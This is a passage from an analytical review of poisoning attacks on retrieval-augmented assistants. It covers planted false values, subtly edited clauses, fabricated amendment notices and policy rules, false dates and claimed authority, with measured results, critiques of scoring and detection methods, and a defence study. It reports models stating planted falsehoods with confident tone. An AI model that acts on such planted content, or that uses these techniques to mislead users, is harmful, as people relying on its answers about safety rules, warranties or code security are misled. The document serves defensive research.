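The weak step is the assumption that only the t representations change. Embedding models like MiniLM and BGE are transformer encoders, so each token's representation also depends on the other tokens in the passage. Changing "24" to "12" therefore changes the representations of "months" and "warranty" too. Since all n terms in the average can change, the argument guarantees only that the embedding moves by no more than the largest change in any token's representation. This bound lacks the factor t/n, so it doesn't guarantee that long passages hide an altered number. Other embedding models use the representation of one special token instead of an average, and the proof doesn't cover them.

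The theorem's second claim, that the gap between numerical change and embedding change has no upper limit, is true but not very informative. Two embeddings of length one can never be more than 2 apart, while two dollar amounts can differ by any sum, so the claim would also hold for an embedding model that ordered every amount correctly. The paper's headline figure, a mean "sensitivity gap" of 1,459, has a similar problem. The formal definition divides a dollar difference by an embedding distance, so the size of the gap depends on whether amounts are in dollars or thousands of dollars.

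There is also a mismatch between the proof and the measurements. The proof concerns the straight-line distance between embeddings, while the thresholds in the measurements apply to 1 minus the cosine similarity. For embeddings of length one, the two are related by

distance² = 2 × (1 − cosine similarity)

BGE's mean similarity of 0.9979 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.065. A check with a threshold of 0.05 would flag such a pair if it used this distance, but not if it used cosine. It might also flag many harmless edits, so it is hardly a defence. Still, the result of no detections holds for one measure at particular thresholds, and does not show that every embedding-based check must fail.

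The measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem because they don't depend on its assumption. Patil ran real encoders on whole passages, so the similarities of 0.998 and above already include any movement in the neighbouring tokens.

### False values in building regulations

Similarity scores show that a false number will probably reach the model, but not whether the model will use it over the true number when both are present. A November 2026 master's thesis by He tested this on building regulations, where a wrong stair width can endanger people. On 4 October 2026, before the first attack, He registered the hypotheses and the thresholds for judging them.

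The tests used LightRAG, an open-source RAG program that searches a knowledge graph as well as passages. To build the graph, a language model had extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from the UK government's Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting the building regulations, and an accompanying manual. Of the 150 test questions, 120 had numerical answers, such as the minimum widths of escape stairs in different kinds of building, and 93 concerned life safety.

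The text attack planted up to five paragraphs per question, which a language model had written to look like provisions of the regulations but with a false value. Each question was asked three times. An answer counted as a successful attack only if it contained the false value, omitted every required correct value and was not a refusal. A question counted as a success if at least two of its three answers did.

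The 22% success rate mentioned earlier (33 of 150 questions) comes from the runs with five planted passages. The registered hypothesis was that the rate would exceed 10%, and a result this high would be very unlikely if the true rate were 10% (p ≈ 0.00001). The outcome often varied across the three runs of the same question. The attacker's value won all three times on 19 questions, twice on 14, once on 24 and never on the other 93.

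This strict rule leaves out a lot of damage. About 60% of the answers to targeted questions no longer contained the correct value, but only about a quarter gave the attacker's value in its place. The rest gave neither value or declined to answer, so a designer who asked for a stair width would still not have received the right figure.

Planting more passages raised the success rate because it increased the false share of the evidence. Averaged over all runs, the success rate rose from 13% with one planted passage to 24% with five. Over the same range, the planted share of the references in each answer rose from about 22% to 42%, even though the number of genuine references also rose, from about 3.5 to 7 per answer.

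The second attack targeted the knowledge graph. The attacker again added ordinary documents, but wrote them so that LightRAG would extract false relations. For instance, hot water appears in several parts of the regulations, and a planted document might apply a rule about it to the wrong cases. This content is closer to misleading context than to a direct value change, because it misstates where a rule applies rather than the number in the rule. The attack could be constructed for 143 of the 150 questions, and the other seven were counted as failures.

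The graph attack succeeded on 22 of 150 questions, contradicting the registered prediction that it would do better than the text attack. Only the text attack succeeded on 20 questions, and only the graph attack succeeded on nine. This difference was too small to meet the thesis's threshold for concluding that the text attack is stronger. In a later run with the graph switched off, planted passages still lowered accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71%. A false value can therefore do harm without the graph, but this run asked each question only once and isn't directly comparable with the others.

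He also compared false values that loosen a requirement, such as a lower minimum stair width, with ones that tighten it. A model might accept stricter values more readily, either because a relaxed safety rule seems suspicious or because newer rules are expected to be stricter. He had both kinds of false value for 127 questions. Both succeeded on 13 questions and neither on 94. Only the looser value succeeded on ten, and only the stricter one on the other ten. With just 20 questions where the results differed, the test could detect only a split of 15 to 5 or wider, so a modest preference in either direction is still possible.

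All these results come from insertion, so the correct values were still in the knowledge base, and often in the same prompt. An in-place edit to the only provision that stated a stair width could have succeeded much more often. Patil's adversary does edit records in place, but Patil mainly measures embeddings and tests a language model on only eight questions. Neither study measures how often an edit to one of several documents changes the answer. The heat-pump company would face this case if someone altered the warranty page but not the manual or the FAQ.

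### Tone and correctness

When the knowledge base was poisoned, leaving the system with conflicting evidence, accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points, from about 63% to 59%. Answers counted as assertive if they stated a requirement with "must" or "shall" and neither hedged nor mentioned a conflict between sources. The drop in assertive answers may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 1.4. Hedging words were about as rare as before.

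These figures combine questions the attacker targeted with questions the attacker left alone, so both changes would probably be larger among the targeted questions. In the poisoned runs, 75% of wrong answers were assertive, compared with 56% of correct ones. But the scoring classed only 16 answers as incorrect, out of 140 that were not fully correct, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Encouragingly, the share of correct answers that mentioned a conflict between sources rose from zero to 9.4%.

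In a later run, He asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The model gave the top rating to 95% of its answers on the clean knowledge base and 75% on the poisoned one. The top rating was also much less reliable on the poisoned knowledge base, where 62% of the answers rated 5 were correct, compared with 91% on the clean one. Among the targeted questions alone, 12% of the top-rated answers were correct.

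He suggests that the model may have picked up its authoritative tone from the planted passages, which imitated the regulations, because it tends to reproduce the style of its sources. An edited warranty page would have the same effect without imitation, because the manufacturer wrote all but one of its words. The customer can't tell from the confident tone of the answer whether to check the "12 months".

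### How much harm a false value does

An attack success rate gives a wrong stair width the same weight as a trivial error. Patil instead defines the harm of a wrong answer as the difference between the false and true amounts, multiplied by a weight for how sensitive the question is. For his main results, he adds up the differences without the weight. The total for 430 altered figures in real tax documents is $243,309.

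Much of that total depends on how Patil designed the experiment. For each of 86 figures, he made four versions that were too high, by $1, $100, $500 and $1,000, and a fifth that was about 3% lower to imitate the previous year's value. The four increases account for $137,686, more than half of the total. The total also counts an error in a figure as money lost. A tax deduction reduces taxable income, so for someone who pays tax at 22%, a deduction overstated by $500 changes the bill by $110. An overstated limit on retirement contributions costs nothing to someone who saves far less than the limit.

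A more realistic estimate would also count the people affected:

harm = people who ask × share who get the false value × share whose decisions it changes × average loss

Suppose 1,000 owners ask about the heat pump's warranty in a year, and the assistant tells 60% of them "12 months". If 5% of pumps break down in their second year, and each owner who believes the cover has ended pays £400 for the repair, the harm is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 × £400, or £12,000. If the attacker had written "23 months" instead, only breakdowns in the 24th month would cause harm, which would come to about £1,000 with breakdowns spread evenly over the year. The size of the error therefore greatly affects the harm to owners, even though it makes almost no difference to the embedding.

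A small error can do more total harm than a large one if more people ask about it. Changing a monthly insurance premium by $10, for example, may do more harm than changing a limit that few people reach by $1,000. An edited record can also affect questions the attacker did not anticipate. An owner who asks "Is my pump still covered after 18 months?" receives a wrong answer because of the same altered figure. In He's experiment, accuracy on untargeted questions was 4 points lower under attack, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out the possibility that the attack had no effect on them.

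Money is not always the right unit for measuring errors, so he gave each building question a weight of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance or property risk and 1 for general matters. This weighting raised the error rate by only half a percentage point on average, so the mistakes were not noticeably concentrated on the most dangerous questions. The weights were uncertain, because a second, blind rating agreed with the first on only 91 of the 150 questions.

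Whether a false value is too high or too low determines who it harms. A minimum stair width that is too low puts occupants at risk, while one that is too high makes a building more expensive. For the heat pump, "12 months" costs the owners money, while "36 months" leads to claims in the third year that the manufacturer must either reject or pay for. The direction of the error can also affect how soon anyone notices. An owner who expects 36 months of cover and has a claim rejected will probably complain, and the company can then trace the error. An owner who believes the cover ended after 12 months pays for the repair and has no reason to contact the company.

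## Subtle factual edits

A subtle factual edit to the warranty page changes some words but leaves "24 months" in place. The assistant can then correctly answer the most common question, how long the warranty lasts, and still mislead customers whose claims depend on the altered words.

### Six edits to the warranty page

Suppose the full page reads:

> The heat pump's warranty lasts 24 months from delivery. It covers the indoor and outdoor units. It excludes damage from power surges, unless the pump's own surge protector failed. The manufacturer must repair faults within 14 days and reimburses the owner for call-out fees.

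The table shows six edits and what each would do if the assistant relied on the altered page alone.

| Edit | Altered text | Question that now gets a wrong answer | Question that still gets a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | The page excludes all surge damage | "My surge protector failed. Does the warranty cover the damage?" | "My surge protector worked. Does the warranty cover the damage?" |
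| Weakened duty | "must repair" becomes "should repair" | "Can I insist on a repair within 14 days?" | "How long do repairs normally take?" |
| Changed start date | "from delivery" becomes "from manufacture" | "Will the warranty still apply in March 2028?" | "Will the warranty still apply in March 2027?" |
| Narrowed scope | The page covers only the indoor unit | "Does the warranty cover the outdoor fan?" | "Does the warranty cover the indoor controls?" |
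| Reversed relation | The owner reimburses the manufacturer for call-out fees | "Who pays for the engineer's visit?" | "Does the warranty cover the outdoor fan?" |
| Old value with a new date | The 2023 page, which gives 12 months, now carries a 2026 date | "How long is the warranty on a new pump?" | "Does the warranty cover the outdoor fan?" |

Unlike the first five edits, the sixth changes the answer a customer gets when asking how long the warranty lasts. The answer becomes "12 months" instead of "24 months", even though the edit alters no figures.

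The changed start date affects only some owners, even when they ask the same question. For the pump made in January 2026 and delivered that July, the assistant gives a wrong answer only about the last six months of cover, from January to July 2028. A tester who asks about a pump in its first year will find nothing wrong.

The service manual and the FAQ protect less against an edited condition than against a changed figure, because short documents tend to repeat the headline number and leave out the conditions. If all three documents say "24 months" but only the warranty page mentions the surge protector, an in-place edit to that page removes the only true statement of the exception.

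### Why they are hard to score and to notice

A tester can check a direct value change by comparing two figures. Patil's software for checking tax documents reduces each numerical claim to four fields: an entity, an attribute, a value and a unit. For the heat pump, these might be "warranty", "standard cover", "24" and "months". All four stay the same when the start date changes. A developer could add a field for the start date, but would then need others for exceptions, duties and scope. Patil limits his approach to numbers because, he argues, a dollar amount is either right or wrong, whereas a claim such as "this policy is effective" calls for judgement.

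*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that most poisoning studies target answers whose correctness can be determined. Changed conditions often give answers that are harder to mark as right or wrong, which probably explains why there is much more evidence about changed values.

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Coverage Under Contradiction* when they built a collection of 63,372 document pairs, each made up of an original and a copy in which a language model reversed one claim. For example, one original said that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal after an infection, and the copy said that it often remains elevated. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs. One judged that 88% of the edited documents no longer supported the original claim, and the other put the figure at 58%.

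Language models did no better on a similar question. Two of them agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance, on whether an original claim and its reversal could both be true. The blood-count example suggests why, since a count could stay elevated for a while and later return to normal. Similarly, a marker could reasonably accept the assistant's reply "The manufacturer repairs faults within 14 days" whether the source has "must repair within 14 days" or "should repair within 14 days".

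Many questions also don't depend on the altered clause. Suppose 2% of customers' questions do, and a supervisor checks 50 randomly chosen answers a month. The chance that none of the 50 involves the clause is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the edit instead changed the length of the warranty, which 40% of customers ask about, an affected answer would almost certainly appear in the first month's sample.

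Asking a model to read the document for flaws is not a reliable alternative. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) altered more than 7,500 contracts by, for example, removing terms, making them vague or using defined words inconsistently. It then asked four models whether altered and original contracts contained a discrepancy. On the larger of the two contract collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged over 90% of the altered contracts but also most of the originals, and its overall accuracy was about 48%. Two of the other models had particular trouble detecting missing terms that the law requires. That makes sense, because a reader can notice a missing term only by knowing that it should be there. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

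### How retrievers handle reversed statements

Tests with negation suggest that when someone inserts an altered copy of a page and leaves the true page in place, the retriever often won't rank the true page above the copy.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated and extended a test built from pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair comes with two questions, one for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so random guessing scores 25%. The original study had found most models at or below that level. In the newer tests, language models that reorder a list of documents did best, though they still fell short of people.

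Unlike the questions in that test, many customers' questions don't favour one version over the other, and Abrishamchian and colleagues' pairs are closer to that situation. They had three retrievers score an original document and its edited copy against the same query, and recorded which version scored higher. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, two embedding models scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. BM25, an older method that compares words rather than embeddings, did so in 84%.

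BM25 does not represent sentence meaning, so this advantage is unlikely to come from detecting negation. More plausibly, some edits removed words that also appeared in the query. If so, the advantage would disappear whenever the customer's question shares no words with the altered clause. An in-place edit also leaves no original for the retriever to rank higher.

### Negated relations in the RAG Paradox study

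In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested what a model answers after reading a reversed statement, which none of these retrieval tests measures. They altered documents by negating the relations between people, places and things and swapping some of the names. In one example, a fictional architect who had pioneered a vertical forest project became someone who had obstructed it. They added the altered documents alongside the originals.

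In their first experiment, Choi and colleagues altered randomly chosen documents from two Wikipedia-based collections and had Llama 3.1 8B answer the usual test questions. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by nearly 21% with one retriever and by 2–4% with the other three. On Natural Questions, it fell by about 10% with BM25 and by 2–5% with the rest. These losses are not directly comparable to the 97% success rate of *PoisonedRAG*, because the edits were not aimed at particular questions and many of the questions had nothing to do with an altered document.

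They also repeated the attack, leaving out one step each time. Leaving out the negation weakened it most, so reversing relations seems to have done more damage than swapping names.

The second experiment used ChatGPT and Perplexity with live web search. The researchers published pages about fictional people, checked that both systems answered five questions per person correctly, and then published altered versions. They did the same for rare species, using existing information.

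| Subject | System | Answers that used altered pages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional people | ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Fictional people | Perplexity | 99% | 100% | 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 100% | 85% |

The collapse for fictional people happened even though the prompt had told both systems to compare their sources and explain any contradictions. For rare species, the systems retrieved altered pages less often and may have known some of the facts from training. A company's warranty terms are more like the case of the fictional people, because few other sources describe them.

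The study is limited as evidence about subtle edits, though, because its altered documents are wrong almost throughout. The edits to the architect's page also negated his birthplace, and the edits to a frog's page negated its membership in its own family of species. Some edits changed a value directly, such as a pointed snout that became blunt, and in that case Perplexity reported that its sources disagreed. The results show that models will repeat reversed relations, but not how often they would repeat a single altered clause on an otherwise accurate page.

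### Weakened advice in a secure-coding knowledge base

Giri and colleagues tested edits closer to a single altered clause. They wrote 40 short rules for programmers, based on OWASP's list of web security risks and the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. A coding assistant would retrieve these rules when a programmer asked, for example, how to store passwords. The researchers corrupted 12 of the rules (30%). In one version of the test, they added false qualifiers that made insecure practices seem acceptable.

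Suppose a rule requires programmers to store all passwords with a slow, salted hash, which makes stolen passwords hard to recover. An edit might narrow the rule to administrators' accounts. An assistant that read the altered rule could still name the correct method and pass a test that checked for it, but a programmer who followed its answer could leave ordinary customers' passwords exposed.

Like Giri and colleagues' other tests, this one measured only detection, and the checking tool detected none of the weakened rules. They suggest that a future study could use software to scan the resulting code for security flaws and observe whether developers change their decisions. That would be a better test than grading the answer's wording because it would measure the damage itself.

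### Values that used to be correct

The sixth edit in the warranty table puts a current date on an old page. In his 86 wrong-year attacks on tax documents, Patil instead changed the values directly, lowering current figures to simulate old ones.

In a smaller test on another set of documents, the wrong-year texts also changed the year from 2025 to 2024. An embedding-based check caught 79% of them but none of the texts that changed an amount by one dollar. Patil attributes the difference to the changed year, which moved the embedding more than a changed amount did. Neither test covers an old page with a false new date.

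The best evidence on old pages comes from *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study without an attacker. It compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and built questions that each had a current and an outdated answer. It tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. The prompt gave the current date and the date when each passage last changed, and told the model to prefer the newest information.

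In the table below, the model first read one current passage and two on a similar topic that didn't contain the answer. It then read the same kind of set with one outdated passage added. In the remaining cases, it expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, without outdated passage | Wrong, without outdated passage | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
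| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 4% | 81% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 5% | 69% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

A single outdated passage at least tripled the share of wrong answers, even when the prompt also contained the current passage. The effect of passage order differed by model. When the prompt contained only these two passages, Qwen was right 70% of the time if the outdated one came first and 42% if the current one did. Llama 3.1 70B did better with the current passage first, at 90% compared with 75%.

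These models are from 2024, and current ones may handle dates better. But every passage in the experiment had an accurate date. A false date on the old warranty page would remove the information a model needs to choose correctly, and the instruction to prefer the newest page could then lead it to the wrong one.

Ranking older pages lower in the search results reduced the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current document from 87% to 70%.

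### Telling an attack from a mistake

An employee who copies terms from another product might change "from delivery" to "from manufacture" by accident, and an attacker might make the same change on purpose. The two pages would be identical, so no analysis of the text could show which change was deliberate.

Whether the accident counts as poisoning depends on the definition. Arzanipour and colleagues define poisoned documents as "adversarially crafted", which requires intent, while OWASP allows for unintentional poisoning. The harm doesn't depend on intent. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite a US lawsuit, *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which the lack of a contract clause waiving certain damages led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee.

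The edit history is the first place to look for a difference, since it can show which account made the change, when, and whether the company had approved new terms. Timing is most useful when real changes follow a schedule. US tax amounts, for example, normally change on 1 January after an announcement in October or November, and Patil's software flags changes outside such periods. If the heat-pump company revises its terms every January, an unannounced edit in June is worth checking. It could still be a late correction, and an attacker with a stolen password would appear in the history as an employee.

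A pattern across several edits can be stronger evidence of tampering than any single edit. Careless errors should sometimes favour the customer and sometimes the company. If each direction were equally likely, the chance that eight independent errors would all reduce the customer's cover would be (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. But the errors may not be independent, since an employee could innocently produce the same pattern by pasting an old template into eight pages.

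Intent is the hardest part to establish, and it usually takes evidence from outside the knowledge base, such as messages or an admission. The company can restore the correct terms without settling intent, but intent affects how widely it should then search for other errors. If the edit was a copying error, the company can check the other pages that used the same source, whereas an attack requires it to review everything changed by the account that made the edit, including clauses no customer has asked about yet.

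## Misleading context: invented terms, notices and rules

Misleading context can leave the heat-pump company's warranty page, service manual and FAQ unchanged. The false material is on a separate page that nobody at the company approved, and it changes what a reader concludes from the original documents.

If the attacker wrote the same false condition into the warranty page itself, that would be a subtle factual edit, because it would change the official terms. An operator can find such an edit by comparing the page with a backup. The same check would miss a separate notice, because every original page would still match its backup.

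### A true warranty and a false condition

Suppose the pump delivered in July 2026 breaks down in October 2027. The owner, who had an independent engineer service it that summer, asks the assistant, "My heat pump has failed after 15 months. Is the repair covered?" The repair is covered because the pump failed within 24 months and the real terms contain no servicing requirement.

An attacker has added a notice which claims that cover lapses unless an authorised dealer services the pump every year. With k at five, the retriever returns the warranty page, the manual, the FAQ, a page on maintenance and the notice. The notice has changed the test that the model applies:

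True terms: covered if the fault occurs within 24 months

With the notice: covered if the fault occurs within 24 months and a dealer has serviced the pump every year

The owner passes the first part of the new test but fails the second. The assistant therefore replies that the warranty lasts 24 months but the claim is void because an independent engineer did the servicing. The warranty period is correct, the page cited for it is real, and the reasoning is sound. A human support agent who trusted the notice would reach the same conclusion.

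The three true documents offer little protection here because none of them mentions servicing, so they don't contradict the servicing condition. A false "12 months" would conflict with all three, which would give the model evidence against it. Adding more correct documents sharply reduced the success of false values in earlier experiments, but it would probably help much less here unless the new documents addressed the condition.

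The company could write "These are the only conditions" on the warranty page, so that the model has text that contradicts any invented conditions. This takes little effort, but the studies discussed here did not test it, and it would not stop a notice presented as a replacement for the whole page.

### Four forms

| Form | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented condition or exception | Cover lapses without a yearly dealer service | The outcome for customers who don't meet the condition |
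| False replacement notice | The warranty period is 12 months from 1 September 2026 | Whether the true record still seems current |
| False policy rule | The installer must approve every repair before the company confirms cover | Answers to many different questions |
| Promotional or slanted text | Independent engineers recommend the paid service plan | What the customer believes or buys |

A replacement notice usually contains a false value, so it overlaps with a direct value change, but it also explains why that value differs from the true one. If one page gives "24 months" and another gives "12 months", the two conflict. The notice removes the apparent conflict by presenting 24 months as the old period and 12 months as the new one. It therefore treats 24 months as once correct, unlike text that presents the true figure as a mistake.

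An invented policy rule is often phrased as a command, like a genuine one. It counts as misleading context because it makes a false claim about the company's policy.

### False amendments to building regulations

He tested three fabricated replacement notices on the building-regulation system he had used to test false values. Each notice stated that a 2026 amendment had changed one figure. He asked about each figure three times with the original two-document store and three times with a 70-document store that included genuine amendment booklets. All 18 answers gave the fabricated value as the current requirement.

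| Provision | True value | Value in the notice | Effect on the rule | Scored correct | Scored partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel distance in a small block of flats | 4.5 m | 3.5 m | Stricter | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Width of certain escape stairs | 800 mm | 900 mm | Stricter | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Guarding at roof edges | 1,100 mm | 1,000 mm | Looser | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The scoring software marked ten answers as correct and none as incorrect. A typical answer gave 800 mm as the stair width in the 2019 text, then said the 2026 amendment had raised it to 900 mm. The software marked it correct because it contained "800 mm". Only the roof notice weakened a safety requirement. The software marked all six answers about it as correct, although a builder who followed them would put up guarding 100 mm too low.

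The attack success rate was 0% under the thesis's strict rule, because no answer left out the correct value entirely. It would have been 100% under Zou and colleagues' looser rule. Neither rule would measure this kind of attack reliably. The looser rule would also count an answer as a successful attack if it mentioned the notice to warn the reader about it.

Scoring by value works only if an answer that contains the true value also endorses it. That usually holds for direct value changes, but a replacement notice can lead the model to mention the true value and then dismiss it. A better test would record which value the answer presents as the one to use now. One proposed method also checks which document and date the answer attributes the value to. This takes more work, since a person or another model has to read the whole answer.

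The experiment shows that such notices can work, but not how often, because the 18 answers came from only three notices and one language model. Even if such notices succeeded only 37% of the time, all three would succeed in about one experiment in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The system also confused versions when nobody had attacked it. He asked it 12 questions about versions on 12 September 2026, 18 days before some genuine amendments took effect. Two larger stores contained these amendments, and with each of them the system presented a future rule as current in one of the five answers scored for this error. It answered correctly when he asked directly whether a rule was in force. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model may read a date correctly and still ignore it when the question is about something else. A customer who asks "How long is the warranty?" would be more likely to get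 a wrong answer than one who asks whether a new warranty period has started.

### False rules that reach many questions

A false policy rule can affect questions the attacker never thought of. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues studied such rules at a simulated military site in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (July 2026). A language model directs three drones, two ground vehicles and a robot that guard five gates. For each operator command, the system retrieves three rules from a base of 60, and the model assigns the machines. One genuine rule keeps at least one machine at every gate. The researchers left the genuine rules in place and added false ones that sent every machine to a single gate.

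A single false rule reached the model for 17 of 20 commands, even though the commands ranged from patrol schedules to unknown vehicles. When the operator asked the system to secure all the gates, the false rule ranked first and the genuine rule about covering every gate ranked second, so the model received both. With five false rules, an average of 2.65 of the three rules the model received were false, which left about one genuine rule for every three commands.

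These numbers measure only retrieval. Solanki and colleagues counted a mission as a failure whenever a false rule reached the model, whatever the machines then did, so their claim that the attack corrupts mission decisions goes further than their evidence. In the building-regulation tests, a single planted passage always reached the model but seldom produced the attacker's value. The attacker in the military study also knew which embedding model the system used, and the store was small and uniform, with 60 rules about one site. A broadly worded rule would face more competition for retrieval among thousands of product documents.

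The paper's defence, CLD-KB, runs two tests on each retrieved rule and blocks the rule if it fails either. One is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a program that learns a boundary around known genuine rules and flags whatever falls outside it. The other uses the fact that every genuine rule belongs to one of three categories: workflow, rules of engagement or capability. If d(r, c) is the distance from rule r to the nearest genuine rule in category c, then

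spread(r) = max d(r, c) − min d(r, c)

with the maximum and minimum taken over the three categories. A rule at distances of 0.05, 0.28 and 0.30 has a spread of 0.25, because it clearly belongs to the first category. A rule at distances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 has a spread of 0.10 and belongs to none in particular. In the experiment, all genuine rules scored above 0.20 and all false ones below 0.15, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.17.

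CLD-KB flagged all 24 false rules and none of the 60 genuine ones, and added about 7 milliseconds per mission. An SVM on its own also caught all 24 but flagged one genuine rule. Two other standard methods caught 13 each, and another two caught none.

Solanki and colleagues placed the threshold in a gap they had observed between the same genuine and false rules they used in the test. They also trained the SVM on the 60 genuine rules they later used to count false alarms. The test contained no new genuine rules, so the perfect score does not show whether the defence detects false rules or merely unfamiliar ones.

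The SVM's published settings point to the second explanation. It measures the likeness of two rules as

exp(−0.1 × d²)

where d is the distance between their embeddings, after each of the 768 numbers has been rescaled to a variance of one. For two different rules from the base, d² averages about 2 × 768, or 1,536, which makes the likeness about e⁻¹⁵⁴, or practically zero. By this calculation, the SVM would treat almost any rule outside its training set as foreign, including a genuine order issued the following week. CLD-KB also deletes flagged rules permanently, so the genuine order would be lost until someone restored it.

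The spread test doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the three categories and on how broad the false rules were. For example, the invented servicing condition concerns only the warranty and would look like any other warranty term.

### Promotional text

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of soft ads, the promotional sentences in the *SafeRAG* benchmark, by counting how often an ad's keywords appeared in the answer. The system received two passages for each question, one of which contained an ad. The models tended to repeat the ads as facts, especially when the researchers placed the ads directly in the text given to the model. Ads in the knowledge base had less effect because the retriever did not always return them.

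A filter that screened the retrieved passages made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the passage around the ad is genuine and helps to answer the question. A compressor, which condenses passages before the model reads them, removed many of the ads. But it also removed the details in which conflicting passages differed, so the system became worse at handling them. A compressor that cut the ad for a service plan might also cut a genuine warranty exception. These results come from 2024 models and questions about Chinese news, so current systems may behave differently.

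Slanted text is harder to judge than an invented condition because it may contain no checkable claim about the product. The false part is often the text's description of itself, as when the service plan's seller writes a comparison and presents it as the work of independent engineers. The rest of the comparison may be opinion, which no record in the knowledge base can confirm or refute.

### Recent dates

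The false notices in these examples have a recent date, an official source or both. Models respond to such cues, though to very different degrees.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed, for example about where an object was. The researchers changed one feature at a time and measured how far the models' choices moved. In one test, they swapped the two sources' track records, which were seven correct reports out of eight and four out of eight. In another, they changed which report described the later event. The table gives results for five of the models.

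| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the sources' records | Effect of event time | Effect of order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 99.8 points | −0.2 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 87.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 25.3 points | −2.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 68.2 points | −13.8 points |
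| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 44.2 points | −8.2 points |

All five models could nearly always tell which source had the better record, but this never affected Qwen3.8-27B's choice. Event time affected the choices of every model in the table. Preferring the later report is reasonable when the dates are true, as they were in this study. The same preference would make a model easier to mislead with a false date, though the study did not test this.

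Relying more on a source's record would help more against a notice from an unknown supplier or forum user than against one an attacker publishes on the manufacturer's own website, which inherits the manufacturer's good record. Operators can encourage models to do this. In an older Qwen model, restating the facts about the sources and adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect of the sources' records from 1 point to 64, but a smaller model barely changed.

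Dates can also affect which passages reach the model. Some RAG systems have a language model reorder the search results before another model answers. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added false publication dates to 100 passages per question and had seven models rank them again. They dated the top passage 1926, the next 1927, and so on to 2025 for the last. Passages moved by an average of two to five places, depending on the model, though one moved by 95.

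The ten highest-ranked passages became up to 4.8 years newer on average. Completely reversing the list would have made them 90 years newer, so relevance still mattered far more than date. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made them look newer. Ranks 11 to 20 are a fairer test because they could have become older or newer, and they became newer in most cases. When Fang and colleagues compared pairs of equally relevant passages, false dates reversed up to 25% of the models' preferences on average. The effect is therefore strongest when two passages differ in little else, as with two pages about the same warranty. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier.

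### Claimed authority

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured the effect of a source's name. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or product. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and calculated

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

where P(A) is the probability that the model chooses the answer in table A. If naming the sources raises that probability from 50% to 80%, the preference is 30 points.

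All the models preferred a fact with a named source to one without. Most also ranked government bodies above newspapers, and both above private individuals and social media users. Having any source mattered much more than having an official one in Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, where a government source gained about 30 points over no source but only about 3 over a social media account.

None of these government bodies existed, so the models were responding to names alone. An invented notice that names a regulator could have the same advantage. But the preference was not very stable, and repeating the less official source's table could reverse it.

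The added effect of an official tone is less clear. Schuster and colleagues presented the facts in plain tables to remove the influence of style. The false building amendments imitated official notices, but the thesis did not compare them with informal versions making the same claim.

He also reviews work on an attack called GRAGPoison, which plants false relations in knowledge graphs and supports them with an invented explanation. The most influential part of that explanation was the claim that the false relation was more recent. Labelling documents by their credibility cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 46%.

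### Why new content is not evidence of fraud

A genuine notice of a warranty change has the same features as a false one. It is new, has a recent date and an official tone, and contradicts the older pages because it is meant to replace them. If a company issues 40 genuine notices in a year and an attacker adds one, an alarm for every new notice would catch the attacker's but also raise 40 false alarms.

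Keeping out new documents also risks excluding genuine updates. He wrote 20 questions whose answers depended on a genuine 2026 amendment to the building guidance. The system answered three correctly without the amendment and 16 with it. With a filter that withheld passages from unapproved documents, it answered 17 correctly, but only because the amendment's wording still reached the model through the knowledge graph. False notices could reach the model the same way. In a store without a graph, the filter would presumably have blocked the genuine amendment.

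Checking whether documents agree doesn't reliably identify false content either. If the company had really shortened the warranty to 12 months, the old manual and FAQ would still outnumber the new notice, and a system that followed the majority would keep giving the old period until someone updated them. A false servicing condition would pass the same check because no other document contradicts it.

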